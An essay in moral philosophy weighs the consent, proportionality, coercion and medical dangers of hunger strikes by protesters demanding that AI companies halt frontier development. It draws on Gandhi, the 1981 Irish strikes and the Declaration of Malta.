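An impartial consequentialist, who holds that people should do whatever leads to the best outcome with everyone's welfare counted equally, rejects the asymmetry. The striker's life counts like any other, so a month of hunger outside Anthropic is as bad as a month of hunger anywhere else. Lange gives the example of choosing between a benefit of 1 for a friend and a benefit of 5 for oneself. Common sense allows either choice, but the impartial consequentialist says one must take the 5. By the same reasoning, a striker who suffers 30 to gain others 10 has made the world worse and should not have fasted.

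This is a serious objection to fasts that achieve little, but not to hunger strikes in general, because consequentialism would require a fast that did more good than harm. It may therefore require people to fast if they think a strike could reduce the risk of human extinction even slightly.

A Kantian might object for a different reason. Immanuel Kant held that people have a duty to themselves not to kill or maim themselves, because a person is not merely a thing to be used for some purpose. Critics often reply that a duty to oneself cannot bind, since one could release oneself from it. Kantians answer that the duty is owed to the humanity in one's own person, and that the individual cannot waive it. If they are right, the striker's consent does not answer the objection.

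Even so, the Kantian objection is much stronger against a fast to the death than against four days without food. Kant left open whether someone who goes to certain death to save their country has committed self-murder. A striker who accepts some risk for a cause and sets health limits, as Callender did, can reasonably claim to be using their strength for a purpose they endorse rather than treating their life as disposable.

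These views disagree partly because they address different questions. The first is whether the striker wrongs anyone, which consent largely settles. The second is whether the fast does enough good to justify the harm, and here the consequentialist seems right to me that the striker's hunger still counts. The striker has the authority to decide whether the fast is worth it, but can decide badly.

### The people who did not agree

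Reichstadter's decision to fast did not mean that his two children had agreed to watch. Apart from the striker, family and close friends usually suffer most. They may worry for weeks, have to care for the striker afterward, or lose the striker altogether. This doesn't mean the striker violates their rights. Mountaineers frighten their parents, but few people think the parents have a right to make them stay at home. But young children depend on a parent in a way that adult friends do not, and a parent who risks lasting injury owes them more than an explanation.

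Emergency staff have agreed in general to treat people who collapse, but not to each particular case, and while they treat a hunger striker they are unavailable to other patients. In *‘On a knife’s edge’*, a study of English and Welsh law, Greenwood-Reeves and Ellwood (2024), a legal academic and a psychiatrist, consider this burden and the distress that self-harming protests cause the public. They argue that neither justifies restraining such protests under the harm principle, the liberal rule that the state may restrain people only to prevent harm to others. Entirely peaceful protests can also upset people and use public money.

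They find that the law is largely consistent with this view. Riot, violent disorder and affray all require unlawful violence, and harming oneself is not unlawful. Some lesser offences of disorderly behaviour that alarms or distresses people might cover an especially gruesome act in public, but the protester could still argue that the conduct was reasonable. Sitting quietly in a chair without eating is very different from such an act.

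This is a good argument against arresting hunger strikers but a weaker one about proportionality, because a burden on others can be too small to justify police action and still need to be weighed. A marathon also needs ambulances, and its organisers are expected to consider whether the race justifies using them.

The target company's employees are a harder case because they may be liable to bear some harm. McMahan thinks civilians who are slightly responsible for their country's unjust war may be liable to small harms, such as the effects of economic sanctions. If frontier AI development threatens people unjustifiably, an engineer who trains the models might similarly be liable to the discomfort of walking past a starving protester. The company's receptionist has contributed much less to the threat, and employees of other firms in the same building have contributed nothing.

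Philosophers disagree about how much an employee must have done to be liable to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one view on which people are liable only if they are blameworthy. Another view requires only that they are morally responsible for the threat. A careful driver who knows that driving carries risks and then loses control of the car might be responsible in this way. An engineer who joined Anthropic in the sincere hope of making AI safer would probably not be liable on the first view but might be on the second. On either view, slight responsibility would justify only slight harm. Distress at seeing someone go hungry might fall within that limit, but being made to feel responsible for a death might well exceed it.

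Finally, a hunger strike can affect imitators and the wider movement. Imitators often consent for themselves, as did Trazzi, who fainted while fasting in support of Reichstadter, but the person who sets the example still has some reason to think about who might follow it. Other campaigners against the AI race have their own plans and reputations, which the public may now associate with a method they would never have chosen.

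### A blockade and a fast in numbers

A comparison with invented numbers helps show how much harm consent removes from the proportionality calculation. Suppose that twenty protesters block the entrance to an AI company for an hour, and 400 workers lose an hour each. Another protester fasts outside for 30 days, or 720 hours. Suppose also that an hour of delay and an hour of hunger each count as one unit of harm, although by the fourth week hunger would surely be worse than waiting on a pavement.

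| Who bears the cost | Blockade | 30-day fast | Does consent remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters | 20 | 720 | Yes |
| Workers at the company | 400 | 10 | No |
| Police or medical staff | 20 | 10 | No |
| The protester's relatives | 0 | 60 | No |
| **Total** | **440** | **800** | |
| **Total after consent** | **420** | **80** | |

The relatives' 60 units represent two people who each spend an hour a day worrying. With everything counted, the fast imposes nearly twice the burden of the blockade. If we leave out the protesters' own burdens because they consented to them, the fast's total is less than a fifth of the blockade's. An impartial consequentialist will use the first comparison and a defender of the strikers the second, so they can agree on every figure and still disagree about which protest was more burdensome.

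The table leaves out the risk of death. If the striker had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying and would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that would add about 350 hours to the striker's row. Consent would remove those hours, but not the relatives' one-in-a-thousand chance of bereavement.

The workers lose 400 hours in total, but each loses only one. Whether the total matters may depend on whether the workers are liable to the delay. If they are, then on one common view of narrow proportionality the protesters need only compare each worker's hour with the threat, however many workers there are. If they are not, the number of workers matters a great deal. A longer blockade could fall under both tests. McMahan allows for *combined justifications*, in which liability covers harm up to some amount and a much greater good has to justify the rest. A worker might be liable to an hour's delay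 but not to a week without access to the building, and the protesters would then have to justify the rest of the week as they would harm to a bystander.

The striker's survival should not count as a benefit of the strike. If the company concedes and the striker eats again, it would be odd to credit the strike with saving a life it put at risk. Parry considers a man who could step in front of a runaway trolley that threatens four people, so that diverting it onto a bystander would save five, just enough to justify the diversion. There seems to be no reason for him to do this. The four people's claims have already counted for as much as they can, and endangering himself does not make the bystander's death any easier to justify. Similarly, a striker's hunger may draw attention to the danger from AI, but it should not give that danger extra weight in judging proportionality.

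### When the danger may not be real

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that either protest would do 10,000 units of good for other people if the danger from AI is real, and none if it is not. The expected good of each is then 10,000 multiplied by the probability that the danger is real. This leaves aside whether protests achieve anything like that much, and uses the same figure for both to isolate the effect of uncertainty.

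Wide proportionality requires the good to be much greater than the harm to people who have neither agreed to it nor become liable to it. Parry mentions five to one as a possible threshold for killing a bystander to save others. The right ratio for delays and worry may well be lower, but this example uses five. The blockade would then need an expected good of at least 2,100 units (five times 420), and the fast at least 400 (five times 80).

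| Chance the danger is real | Expected good | Blockade (needs 2,100) | Fast (needs 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | Proportionate | Proportionate |
| 10% | 1,000 | Disproportionate | Proportionate |
| 1% | 100 | Disproportionate | Disproportionate |

The danger must have at least a 21% chance of being real for the blockade to be proportionate, but only a 4% chance for the fast. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could therefore consistently support the fast and oppose the blockade. At 1%, even the fast is disproportionate, because it still burdens the relatives and the medical staff.

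An impartial consequentialist would reach the opposite ranking, because they count every burden, including the striker's, and ask only that the good exceed the total. The blockade then needs a 4.4% chance and the fast needs 8%, so at 6% the blockade would be worthwhile and the fast would not. Uncertainty weighs more heavily against the blockade only if burdening other people requires more justification than burdening oneself. I think it does, so protesters who might be misjudging the danger need a better reason to waste other people's mornings than to waste their own month.

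Refusals also matter more for the blockade than for the fast. On Parry's account, if people validly refuse the protesters' protection, their share of the benefit doesn't count toward the expected good. At a 50% chance, and with the benefit spread evenly, the blockade would become disproportionate if more than 58% of the beneficiaries refused, and the fast only if more than 92% did.

Uncertainty also affects the workers' liability. On McMahan's account, people are liable because they are responsible for a threat of unjustified harm, and if the danger is not real, there may be no such threat. Protesters who are unsure about the danger should therefore be unsure whether the workers are liable to any delay. The striker's waiver does not depend in the same way on whether the danger is real, since a person can agree to go hungry knowing that the fear behind the protest may be mistaken.

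Protesters can reply that exposing everyone to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe is already a wrong, whether or not the catastrophe happens, just as a drunk driver does wrong by driving home even if he hits nobody. This is a good reply if the chance really is one in ten, but it gets weaker as the chance falls, because people impose small risks on one another all the time, and careful drivers do not wrong the pedestrians they pass. So to show that the workers are liable, the protesters have to show that catastrophe is likely enough for building frontier AI to resemble drunk driving more than careful driving, and not just that it would be terrible.

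## Does a hunger strike coerce its target?

A hunger strike may barely affect bystanders, but its target can still complain of coercion. When Bobby Sands died in 1981, a British tabloid exulted that "Blackmail has failed!", according to Inquest. Delmas quotes an Israeli minister who called a strike by 1,200 Palestinian prisoners "extortion", and an Australian minister who accused a hunger-striking asylum seeker of "emotional blackmail". An AI company could similarly complain that its managers have a decision to make about their own work and a person outside is trying to make it for them by getting ill.

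Delmas rejects the defence, often made by supporters, that strikers coerce nobody because they only decline to eat. On Delmas's account, prison strikes often succeed because they are coercive, with strikers using violence against their own bodies to force a choice on officials. But it doesn't follow that the strikers do wrong. In *The Possibility of Choice*, Pallikkathayil (2011) distinguished two common uses of "coercion", one covering any constraint on another person and the other only wrongful constraint. Delmas uses the wider sense, whereas the tabloid plainly meant a wrong. Two people can therefore agree on everything a striker does but disagree on whether to call it coercion.

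### When pressure becomes coercion

Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, defines coercion as interference meant to compel people to act as they otherwise would not. A landowner who wants a trespasser gone can drag him off the land (force), tell him falsely that the place is on fire (deceit), or tell him to leave or pay a fine (deterrence). Deterrence leaves the trespasser a choice, because he can pay the fine and stay.

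A hunger striker who coerces a company does so by deterrence. A fast outside Anthropic may make continuing to train a model more damaging or more distressing, but it doesn't prevent the engineers from doing so. A striker who secretly ate, or who pretended to be ready to die, would also be using deceit.

An act or threat is coercive only if it burdens its target enough to matter. In Aitchison's examples, threatening to sing in an irritating voice isn't coercive, and blocking a road for an hour is an inconvenience, but blocking it for a week is coercion. The first few days of a lone fast outside a large company probably don't meet this standard. A fast in its fifth week, with television crews waiting for the striker to collapse, may meet it. A strike can therefore become coercive over time even if the striker does nothing different.

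Whether a hunger strike is wrong needs a separate argument. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) discusses Green, who threatens to hurt Brown to keep him out of Malibu. Brown stays away, so Green never hurts him, and philosophers disagree about what she has done wrong. One explanation is that she threatened to do something she had no right to do. That wouldn't make a hunger strike wrong, because people have a right not to eat. But it doesn't explain all wrongful threats. A blackmailer who demands money to keep a true secret does wrong, even if anyone is free to publish it.

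The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested distinguishing threats from offers by comparing each with a baseline. A threat makes people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, whereas an offer makes them better off if they accept. The baseline is hard to choose. A hunger strike may well leave Anthropic worse off than it would be in an ordinary week. But nobody owes a company good press, so the strike may not leave Anthropic with less than other people owe it.

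### Why a company would care

Delmas describes a hunger striker's demand as "your money or my life", whereas a mugger threatens the victim's life. This is an unusual threat to make to a stranger, but prison officials have a reason to concede because they owe prisoners a duty of care.

A company has no such duty, so the threat can work only through its reputation or the pity of the people inside. Callender's remark that a 40-day fast would be bad press for Anthropic appealed to its reputation, as a boycott or a hostile leaflet would. Companies have to tolerate a good deal of this kind of pressure.

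Pressure through pity is more troubling, because it works only on people decent enough to feel pity. It would not move a chief executive who didn't care whether the striker lived. This is the main reason people call hunger strikes "blackmail".

### Moral blackmail

Lai (2024), in *Sit-ins, Blockades, and Lock-ons*, uses the philosopher Simon Keller's idea of moral blackmail. A moral blackmailer arranges things so that the other person must either do what the blackmailer wants or do something wrong. In one example, a man going on holiday leaves his dog on the doorstep of a neighbour who has refused to look after it. He knows that the neighbour thinks it wrong to let a dog die, and so will have to take it in. The tactic would not work on a neighbour who was willing to let the dog die, and it rewards the man for behaving badly.

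Lai compares anti-abortion activists who chained themselves together in a clinic with climate activists who locked themselves to railway tracks to stop coal trains. In both cases the target could not carry on without risking injury to the protesters. Lai assumes, for the sake of the example, that providing abortions is permissible and exporting coal is not. On that assumption, the clinic protest was moral blackmail because it made a permissible act wrong. The railway protest was not, because it only gave the mining company another reason to stop exporting coal, which it already had a duty to do.

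A protest is not justified merely because it adds to a duty its target already has. Kidnapping strangers and tying them to the tracks would also give the company more reason to stop. Lai therefore requires protesters to endanger only themselves and to have a goal worth the disruption. A colleague may owe an apology for a curt email, but it would be absurd to lock oneself to the colleague's door to get it.

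Hunger strikes differ from both blockades in who causes the harm. If a coal train ran over an activist, the company would have killed them. Callender's injuries would come from not eating, not from Anthropic continuing to train models. Refusing his demands would be wrong only if Anthropic had a duty to protect him from himself by conceding. Lai (2026), in *Extortions, Threats To Self-Harm, and Resistance*, argues that such a duty does not normally arise. People are generally responsible for their own well-being when they can look after it without unreasonable burden, and they cannot hand that responsibility to someone else just by making a threat. This may change if injustice makes it unreasonably burdensome for people to look after themselves, or if the target already had a duty to do what they are asking.

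A hunger striker morally blackmails a company by leaving it only wrongful ways to refuse, which is hard to do when the demand is a full halt. If the company already ought to halt, the strike adds to a duty it already has. If the company does no wrong by carrying on, it may still refuse, because a striker who is free to go home and eat remains responsible for the harm. In that case the striker may be exploiting guilt that the staff have no reason to feel, which is unkind but isn't moral blackmail.

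A hunger strike is more open to the charge of coercion when its demand is small. If a single sentence would save someone's life, most people would think they ought to say it, even if they had no duty to say it the day before. A striker who asks for very little might therefore create a new obligation, like the man who left his dog. Reichstadter's request for a meeting is more open to this objection than a demand that Anthropic close its main business. Still, an hour's conversation is a small obligation to force on anybody, and a company that admits its work could endanger the public arguably already owed people an explanation.

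Both sides can accept this test and still disagree, because a striker thinks the company has a duty to stop and the company thinks it doesn't. Sincerity cannot show who is right, since the clinic activists also believed their cause was just. Lai adds that protesters who have not taken care to inform themselves may have no claim on anyone's attention. But the strikers don't have to prove that catastrophe is certain. If the chance is high enough to make building frontier AI resemble drunk driving, the company already has a duty to stop.

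### Gandhi's fast and the Poona Pact

Gandhi believed that his fasts, unlike the suffragette and Irish strikes, avoided coercion by appealing to people's consciences. Delmas describes Gandhi's fasts as pleas to fellow Indians. His fast of September 1932 is a hard test of the distinction between coercing people and appealing to their consciences.

In August 1932 the British government announced a plan for dividing seats in India's provincial legislatures. It gave separate electorates to the "Depressed Classes", people whom caste Hindus treated as untouchable, so that in some constituencies only they would vote. B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer and their most prominent leader, had argued for this because he expected representatives who depended on caste Hindu votes to serve caste Hindus. Gandhi, then in a British jail near Poona, thought separate electorates would permanently divide Hindu society,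 and on 20 September he began a fast to the death against them.

Four days later Ambedkar and caste Hindu leaders signed the Poona Pact. Ambedkar gave up separate electorates in exchange for roughly twice as many reserved seats. Depressed Classes voters would choose a shortlist for each seat, and voters of all castes would then pick the winner. The British government accepted the change, and Gandhi ended his fast.

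Gandhi said he was trying to stir the conscience of caste Hindus, and some responded by opening temples and wells to people they had long shut out. But Ambedkar had to make the concession, and Gandhi had not convinced him. Ambedkar feared that caste Hindus would take revenge on the Depressed Classes if Gandhi died. In *What Congress and Gandhi Have Done to the Untouchables* (1945), he condemned the fast for coercing a helpless people into surrendering their constitutional safeguards.

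The extra seats in the pact don't show that Ambedkar agreed freely, because people under pressure often get something in return. A defender of Gandhi can still argue that the seats made the pact a real bargain. But Gandhi's own standard required a change of disposition as well as behaviour, and by that standard the fast failed with Ambedkar even though he signed.

In *Coercion, Resistance and the Radical Side of Non-Violent Action*, Aitchison (2018) disputes Gandhi's claim that self-suffering works purely by converting opponents. Aitchison also rejects the philosopher Vinit Haksar's argument that nonviolent action is not coercive if its aims are morally justified. The Poona case supports Aitchison on both points, because someone could think Gandhi was right about separate electorates and still see that Ambedkar signed under duress.

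Faculti (2022) introduces Aitchison's discussion of hunger strikes in terms of their communicative, coercive and expressive roles. A single fast can play all three, often with different people, so no one label fits the whole of it. Reichstadter was communicating with Anthropic's employees when he hoped to find ten people of integrity among them, and pressuring Amodei when he said he would continue until the two met. His fast could also express his refusal to go along with the race, whether or not anyone at the company listened.

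Ambedkar's objection carries less weight against the AI strikers because they have so little power. Gandhi had an enormous following, and the people who lost their separate electorates were among the poorest in India. *Migrant hunger strikes as radical recognition* (Kourakis, 2025), excerpted by Detention Landscapes, argues similarly that comparing immigration detainees' hunger strikes to emotional blackmail ignores how much more powerful the state is. Yet a successful strike might still harm people who had no part in it. If a company stopped all its work to end a fast, its customers, and anyone who might have benefited from later models, would have had no say in the decision.

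### Pressing a company on public policy

That is close to the standard democratic objection to coercive protest. The political philosopher John Rawls held that civil disobedience may warn and admonish but should not threaten, and Peter Singer and Jürgen Habermas took similar views. Aitchison identifies two worries behind these views. Coercion may let a determined minority override a majority, and it may treat fellow citizens as obstacles when we should be reasoning with them. Both worries are about private people using coercion in politics, so they can apply to a lawful fast as well as to law-breaking.

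No majority voted for Anthropic to build its next model, so pressing the company to stop does not overturn a vote. Companies often change their plans under pressure from customers, investors and unions. The objection is stronger when the strikers want to decide public policy. An official who issued an emergency order to save one faster's life would give that person far more influence than an ordinary voter has. Reichstadter's second fast, at City Hall, and the two governmental conditions in Callender's list are therefore harder to defend against this objection than a request to a company about its own conduct, even though officials have a clearer duty to listen.

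Aitchison thinks coercion can be justified even in a democracy as a way to resist domination, which is power over people who have no adequate means to control it. The domination must be intense enough to damage the basic interests of some present or future group, and entrenched enough that the powerful can prevent argument from changing anything. Undocumented migrants, for instance, live under laws they have no vote on, and coercion may substitute for the political rights they lack. Coercion may also counter private interests that have too much influence over policy, and Aitchison's example is the oil and gas industry in the United States.

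A California voter on hunger strike outside Anthropic cannot easily claim to lack political rights. Shadrach, fasting in India, had a better claim, since he could not vote for the American legislators who might regulate the companies. The voter could still appeal to the remedial argument, but would have to show that AI companies' money and access prevent lawmakers from giving the danger a fair hearing, not just that lawmakers heard the protesters' argument and disagreed.

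Several theorists defend a more limited kind of pressure. As Aitchison reports, Daniel Markovits thinks protesters may force people to reconsider an issue but may not force the outcome. Reichstadter's demand for a halt does not fit that rule, but his willingness to end his strike in return for an explanation fits it well. Aitchison replies that getting an issue onto the agenda is often not enough, citing climate change, where campaigners won the public argument for cutting emissions long ago but policy did not follow. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is still much more contested, so for now the strikers have a good case for pressing companies to answer them but a weaker one for trying to compel a particular result.

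AI strikers also have their own reason to care about the difference between persuasion and coercion, since they accuse the companies of imposing a terrible risk on everybody without asking. Aitchison warns that activists who see no difference between convincing people and imposing on them cannot consistently object when corporations impose their own preferences. He would also rule out using fear as a weapon, such as by sending threatening letters or making "home visits" to animal researchers. Fasting outside a company's office is quite different from fasting outside an employee's house, where the family would have to walk past the striker.

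### The empty-threat dilemma

All of this assumes that the strike puts real pressure on the company, and one critic told Trazzi before his fast that it would not. The critic argued that DeepMind could wait for him to stop if he was not willing to die. If he did die, the world would lose someone who could have done more good alive, and DeepMind should still ignore him. The critic did not expect Trazzi to starve himself to death or even to serious harm, which made the threat empty. Sheremet announced that he would fast for one to three weeks, which was plainly not a threat to die either.

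The dilemma oversimplifies the case of a striker who means to stop in time. Trazzi fainted on the seventh day, presumably without expecting to. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat can work by creating a risk that neither side fully controls, as when a driver edges a car towards another in a narrow road. A company cannot be certain that a striker who intends to survive will survive. It may also lose some goodwill each day of the strike, long before anybody is in danger.

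Trazzi answered that if he fasted, other people might too. He had announced the fast as support for Reichstadter, and Sheremet soon joined him. People who want publicity or allies don't need their target to give in, so it doesn't matter to them if the threat is empty. The critic granted that Trazzi seemed to be right about that. Someone else in the same online discussion objected that recruits would face the same problem unless they were willing to die, in which case they would be taking a greater risk than the person who had drawn them in.

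The publicity defence has a drawback. A striker who publicly vows to continue until the chief executive answers but privately plans to stop next week is bluffing. Announcing limits in advance, as Callender did, avoids this deceit but lets the company know that it can wait.

Critics who think DeepMind could comfortably ignore Trazzi should not also say that he was coercing it, because a threat that everyone knows is empty does not constrain its target.

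### What it costs a company to refuse

A simple model with invented numbers helps show which demands a strike could force on a company that considered only its own interests. Suppose the company refuses a demand. If the striker stops unharmed, the bad publicity does the company 2 units of damage. If the striker dies or suffers lasting injury, the damage is 200 units. With a 5% chance of death or lasting injury, the expected damage from refusing is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200, or 11.9 units.

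Suppose next that a full halt would cost the company 10,000 units, because it would lose most of its business while its rivals carried on. A warning label on every product would cost 8. The conditional pause pledge costs little today, but the company might have to honor it later. If halting alongside its rivals would cost only 1,000 units, and the company saw a 0.3% chance of having to do so, the expected cost would be 3 units. Awkward questions from investors would add 1 unit, bringing the pledge's total expected cost to 4.

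Conceding may also encourage more strikes. The Australian minister whom Delmas quotes said his department had warned him that giving in could bring hundreds or thousands of hunger strikes the next day. In the model, the effect is much smaller, with conceding leading on average to half an extra strike, which the company refuses. This adds half the harm of refusing a strike to the harm of conceding, so conceding is better for the company only if meeting the demand itself does less than half as much harm as refusing.

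| Chance of serious harm | Expected cost of refusing | Most it is worth paying to concede | Full halt (10,000) | Conditional pledge (4) | Warning label (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1% | 4.0 | 2.0 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| 5% | 11.9 | 6.0 | Refuse | Concede | Refuse |
| 20% | 41.6 | 20.8 | Refuse | Concede | Concede |

A hunger strike cannot force a full halt, however much danger the striker is in. Even if the striker were certain to die, ending the strike would be worth only 100 units to the company, less than it would lose by halting. So a hunger strike is least able to force the company to meet the demand that would change the most. This also supports the critic's view that dying for a full halt would be a waste.

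In this example, the company loses little by making the pledge, mainly because it doubts that it will ever have to keep it. If it thought the chance of a joint halt was 2%, the pledge would leave it 21 units worse off, and it would refuse even at a 20% chance of serious harm. Strikers want the pledge because they hope it will make a joint halt more likely, but the more it does so, the more reluctant a self-interested company would be to make it. A chief executive who is frightened of the race might instead regard a joint halt as a gain.

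The result also depends heavily on how many more strikes the company should expect if it concedes than if it refuses. If each concession led to one extra strike, as damaging as the present one, the company would gain nothing by conceding, even if meeting the demand did it no harm. Fears of many more strikes may be exaggerated because, as Delmas observes, starving oneself is very hard on the striker. Refusing can also encourage imitators, especially if a striker dies and supporters treat the death as martyrdom.

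In such a model, the striker's leverage rises with the danger to their health, so health limits that make a strike safer also weaken the pressure on the company. This gives anyone using the model to plan tactics a reason to be suspicious of the pressure rather than the limits.

The model leaves out anything the company's leaders care about besides the company's interests. They may want the striker to live for the striker's own sake, or come to think the demand is right. If they concede because the fast made them reconsider their work, it has persuaded them, even though it also pressured them.

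### Answering a striker without giving in

A company can respond to a hunger strike without conceding. Delmas argues that prison authorities owe it to every hunger striker, whatever the demand, to record the complaint, provide independent medical supervision, keep the family informed, allow contact with journalists and lawyers, and start an independent inquiry. Anders Breivik, who committed a mass murder in Norway, went on hunger strike for a better PlayStation and more adult games. On Delmas's view, the prison owed him medical supervision and a review of his complaint, but it did not have to meet his demands.

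A company has fewer duties than a prison, but it could still reply in writing, let staff talk to the striker and offer access to an independent doctor. In the calculation above, if medical help cut the chance of serious harm from 5% to 1%, the loss from refusing would fall from 11.9 units to about 4, and even the pledge would no longer be worth making. A suspicious striker might see the offer of help as an attempt to weaken the protest, but it would be a humane way to do so as long as the striker remained free to decline.

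Meeting the striker is more complicated, because a meeting was one of Reichstadter's demands. Lai suggests that refusing to give in can indicate an oppressor's unwillingness to engage in moral dialogue. Whether Anthropic oppresses anybody is part of its disagreement with Reichstadter, so its silence doesn't prove that much. But a conversation would have required little of Anthropic and left every decision about AI with the company.

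The worry about precedent also applies to meetings. If executives meet only the critics who stop eating, other critics have a reason to stop eating. A company could avoid this by holding regular public meetings with its critics and answering serious letters whether or not the writer is on hunger strike. Reichstadter had delivered a letter at the start of his protest, so a company with that policy could have met him in response to it.

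## Self-harm, consent and imitation

A company that offers a hunger striker a doctor and accepts a refusal assumes that the striker understands the danger and is free to decide. The moral force of the striker's consent depends on the same assumption, which can stop being true some weeks into a fast because prolonged hunger affects the mind as well as the body.

### The medical dangers

Haselwarter and colleagues write that a hunger strike can have lasting effects, including kidney failure, inflammation of the colon and Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, a brain disorder that can permanently damage memory. Starvation can also cause clouded consciousness, delusions or psychotic episodes. Refusing fluids is even more dangerous. Many of the asylum seekers who refused fluids on the German city square quickly became seriously ill, with symptoms including loss of consciousness and shock.

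The ten men who died in the Irish hunger strike of 1981 had gone between 46 and 73 days without food. Those figures don't show when lasting injury began, so 46 days can't be treated as a safe limit. Trazzi fainted on his seventh day.

Survival figures also leave out injuries. Haselwarter and colleagues describe a 64-day partial fast by 45 undocumented migrants in an occupied building in Belgium. All of them survived, but they had kidney and neurological symptoms, and no researcher followed up to see whether the damage lasted.

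The danger continues after a striker starts eating again. When a starved body begins to process food, the balance of salts in the blood can shift suddenly and stop the heart, a condition called refeeding syndrome. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* describes how rescuers at the end of the Second World War gave food quickly to Holocaust survivors, who then sickened and died. Many physicians could not explain the deaths at first. A long hunger strike therefore requires medical care when it ends as well as while it lasts, even if the company has conceded.

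### When consent is sound

A striker must first have the capacity to decide. *Suicide risk assessment*, a review of clinical practice, divides this capacity into understanding the relevant information, appreciating that it applies to oneself, reasoning about the options, and expressing a clear and consistent choice. Appreciation may be the hardest for a healthy young striker, who can know that fasting damages organs without quite believing it will damage their own. A few days before he fainted, Trazzi wrote that he thought the London protest was relatively safe given how short the strikes had been so far, though he was open to being shown otherwise.

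A diagnosis of mental illness does not by itself show that someone lacks the capacity to decide, according to *Redesigning Prison Healthcare*, which covers hunger strikes by patients in custody. It says clinicians should consider a psychiatric assessment if they suspect psychosis or a severe mood disorder.

Strikers also need accurate information, including about the protest's chances of success, because they accept the medical risks for the sake of what it might achieve. Doctors can explain those risks, but they can't say whether the protest will work. If a patient agrees to a painful treatment because someone has wildly exaggerated its success rate, the consent is flawed even if the patient knew about the pain. Friends who tell a striker that one more week will surely persuade the company may be undermining the striker's consent in the same way.

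Fear of AI can distort the decision in another way. Suppose a 22-year-old could normally expect to live another 60 years, but believes there is an even chance that AI will kill everyone in ten. They would then expect to live only 35 more years on average (half of 60 plus half of 10), so a risk of dying on hunger strike seems little more than half as bad to them as it would to someone without the fear. If the fear is mistaken, they have undervalued their life by 25 years. Shadrach reasoned similarly when he said he might consider fasting to death if superintelligence were likely within a year. Acting on a disputed forecast doesn't mean that someone lacks capacity, but a striker whose friends all share the forecast may have nobody to question it.

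Group pressure can make consent unsound even when the striker is well informed. The WMA says that decisions made under threats, peer pressure or coercion lack moral force, and warns that the pressure can come from relatives as well as authorities or other strikers. Haselwarter and colleagues add that in a public camp, ringleaders can influence a striker's choice, and so can the fences and tents that separate strikers from everyone else. The AI strikers sat outside alone or in pairs and could walk away, though several had online followers who were counting the days.

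It also matters whether a striker could stop at any point without humiliation. In 1981 prisoners joined the strike as others died, and a man who gave up might have felt that stopping betrayed the dead. The Indian activist Sonam Wangchuk was in an easier position. According to *Indian activist Wangchuk ends 26-day hunger strike* (Associated Press, 2026), his fast had helped to energise a youth movement, and when it ended the demonstrators vowed to carry on until the education minister resigned. A striker whose cause can continue without the fast has less reason to feel that stopping is a defeat.

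### Were the Irish strikers suicides?

Doctors distinguish hunger strikers from suicidal patients mainly by intent, since most strikers hope to live. This matters because many countries' laws allow doctors to detain people at high risk of suicide, and applying those laws to a mentally competent protester would end the protest by treating it as an illness.

*Suicide risk assessment* describes a proposal by Large and Ryan that doctors should override a patient only when the patient lacks the capacity to decide, however high the risk of suicide. A doctor would then ask both people the same questions, and the consequences would depend less on which label fits.

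Whether the 1981 Irish hunger strikes counted as suicide mattered a great deal to Catholics, whose Church traditionally condemns suicide as self-murder. Many commentators in Britain, including some clergymen, condemned the strikers for killing themselves. In *Thoughts on Hunger Strikes*, the Dominican priest Herbert McCabe replied that we can test this by asking whether the protester's purpose would have failed if a miracle had kept the protester alive.

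McCabe's first example is a Czech student who burned himself to death in protest at the Soviet invasion. The student meant to influence people by dying, so survival would have defeated the purpose. Captain Oates left his share of the food to his companions on an Antarctic expedition and walked out into the snow. If he had found a store of food, he would have gladly come back. McCabe thought a hunger striker who would eat once the demand was met was like Oates, while one who sought to discredit the authorities by dying was like the student.

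According to McCabe, the Jesuit moralist Henry Davis thought a hunger strike was justifiable only if it had a good chance of success, and so of survival. In a campaign of successive strikes, where pressure builds with each death, the first strikers have no such chance. McCabe disagreed with Davis, answering that Oates had almost no chance either and still did not seek his own death. This seems right about what a striker intends, but the odds still matter to whether the risk is worth taking.

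McCabe also argued that refusing food is an omission, and that it is harder to say that someone has taken a life by refraining from acting. This is the weaker part of his case. *Voluntary stopping of eating and drinking*, an article on medical ethics, points out that people can intentionally cause death by omission, so suicide need not involve a positive act. It contrasts suicide with stopping a patient's ventilator, where an underlying disease causes the death. A healthy striker has no such disease. The objection doesn't affect McCabe's test, which depends on the striker's purpose and not on whether the striker acts or refrains.

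McCabe's argument about omissions also applied to the government. Bobby Sands could have saved his life by eating, and Margaret Thatcher could have saved it by conceding better prison conditions. McCabe thought the case for calling Thatcher a murderer was exactly as strong as the case for calling Sands a suicide. He rejected both labels, but he thought the strikers lacked sufficient grounds for fasting and the government lacked sufficient grounds for refusing their demands.

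The AI strikers pass McCabe's test easily. Trazzi stopped when doctors told him to, and Callender listed eight ways in which his fast could end. The answer would be less clear for someone who hoped for a concession but thought a death would serve the cause nearly as well, or whose purpose changed during the fast. An impossible demand should also worry a striker's friends, because the fast can't end with the demand being met, though making such a demand doesn't mean the striker is suicidal.

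A person can be both protesting and in despair. *Self-harm as a form of resistance in the juvenile detention center*, a study of a youth prison in Halle, East Germany, in the 1980s, counts both hunger strikes and suicide attempts as nonviolent resistance by inmates. In an online discussion of the AI strikes, one participant wanted a firm rule against giving up one's life for the cause, fearing that suicidal people would convince themselves that their deaths would reduce the risk of extinction and not seek help. That is a good reason to ask strikers about hopelessness as well as politics, since a striker who gives political reasons may also feel hopeless.

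### What the Declaration of Malta asks of doctors

The WMA last revised the Declaration of Malta in 2017. Under it, doctors should assess a striker's capacity, take a detailed medical history as early as possible and explain the likely harm in plain language. The doctor should then ask the striker to explain it back, since people often nod at things they have not understood.

During the fast, the doctor should find out every day whether the striker wants to continue, and what the striker wants done if they become unable to communicate. The two should talk in private, out of the hearing of other strikers. Doctors must not put undue pressure on strikers to stop or make treatment depend on their stopping. They can still give frank advice, and the two doctors who told Trazzi to stop acted as doctors should under the Declaration.

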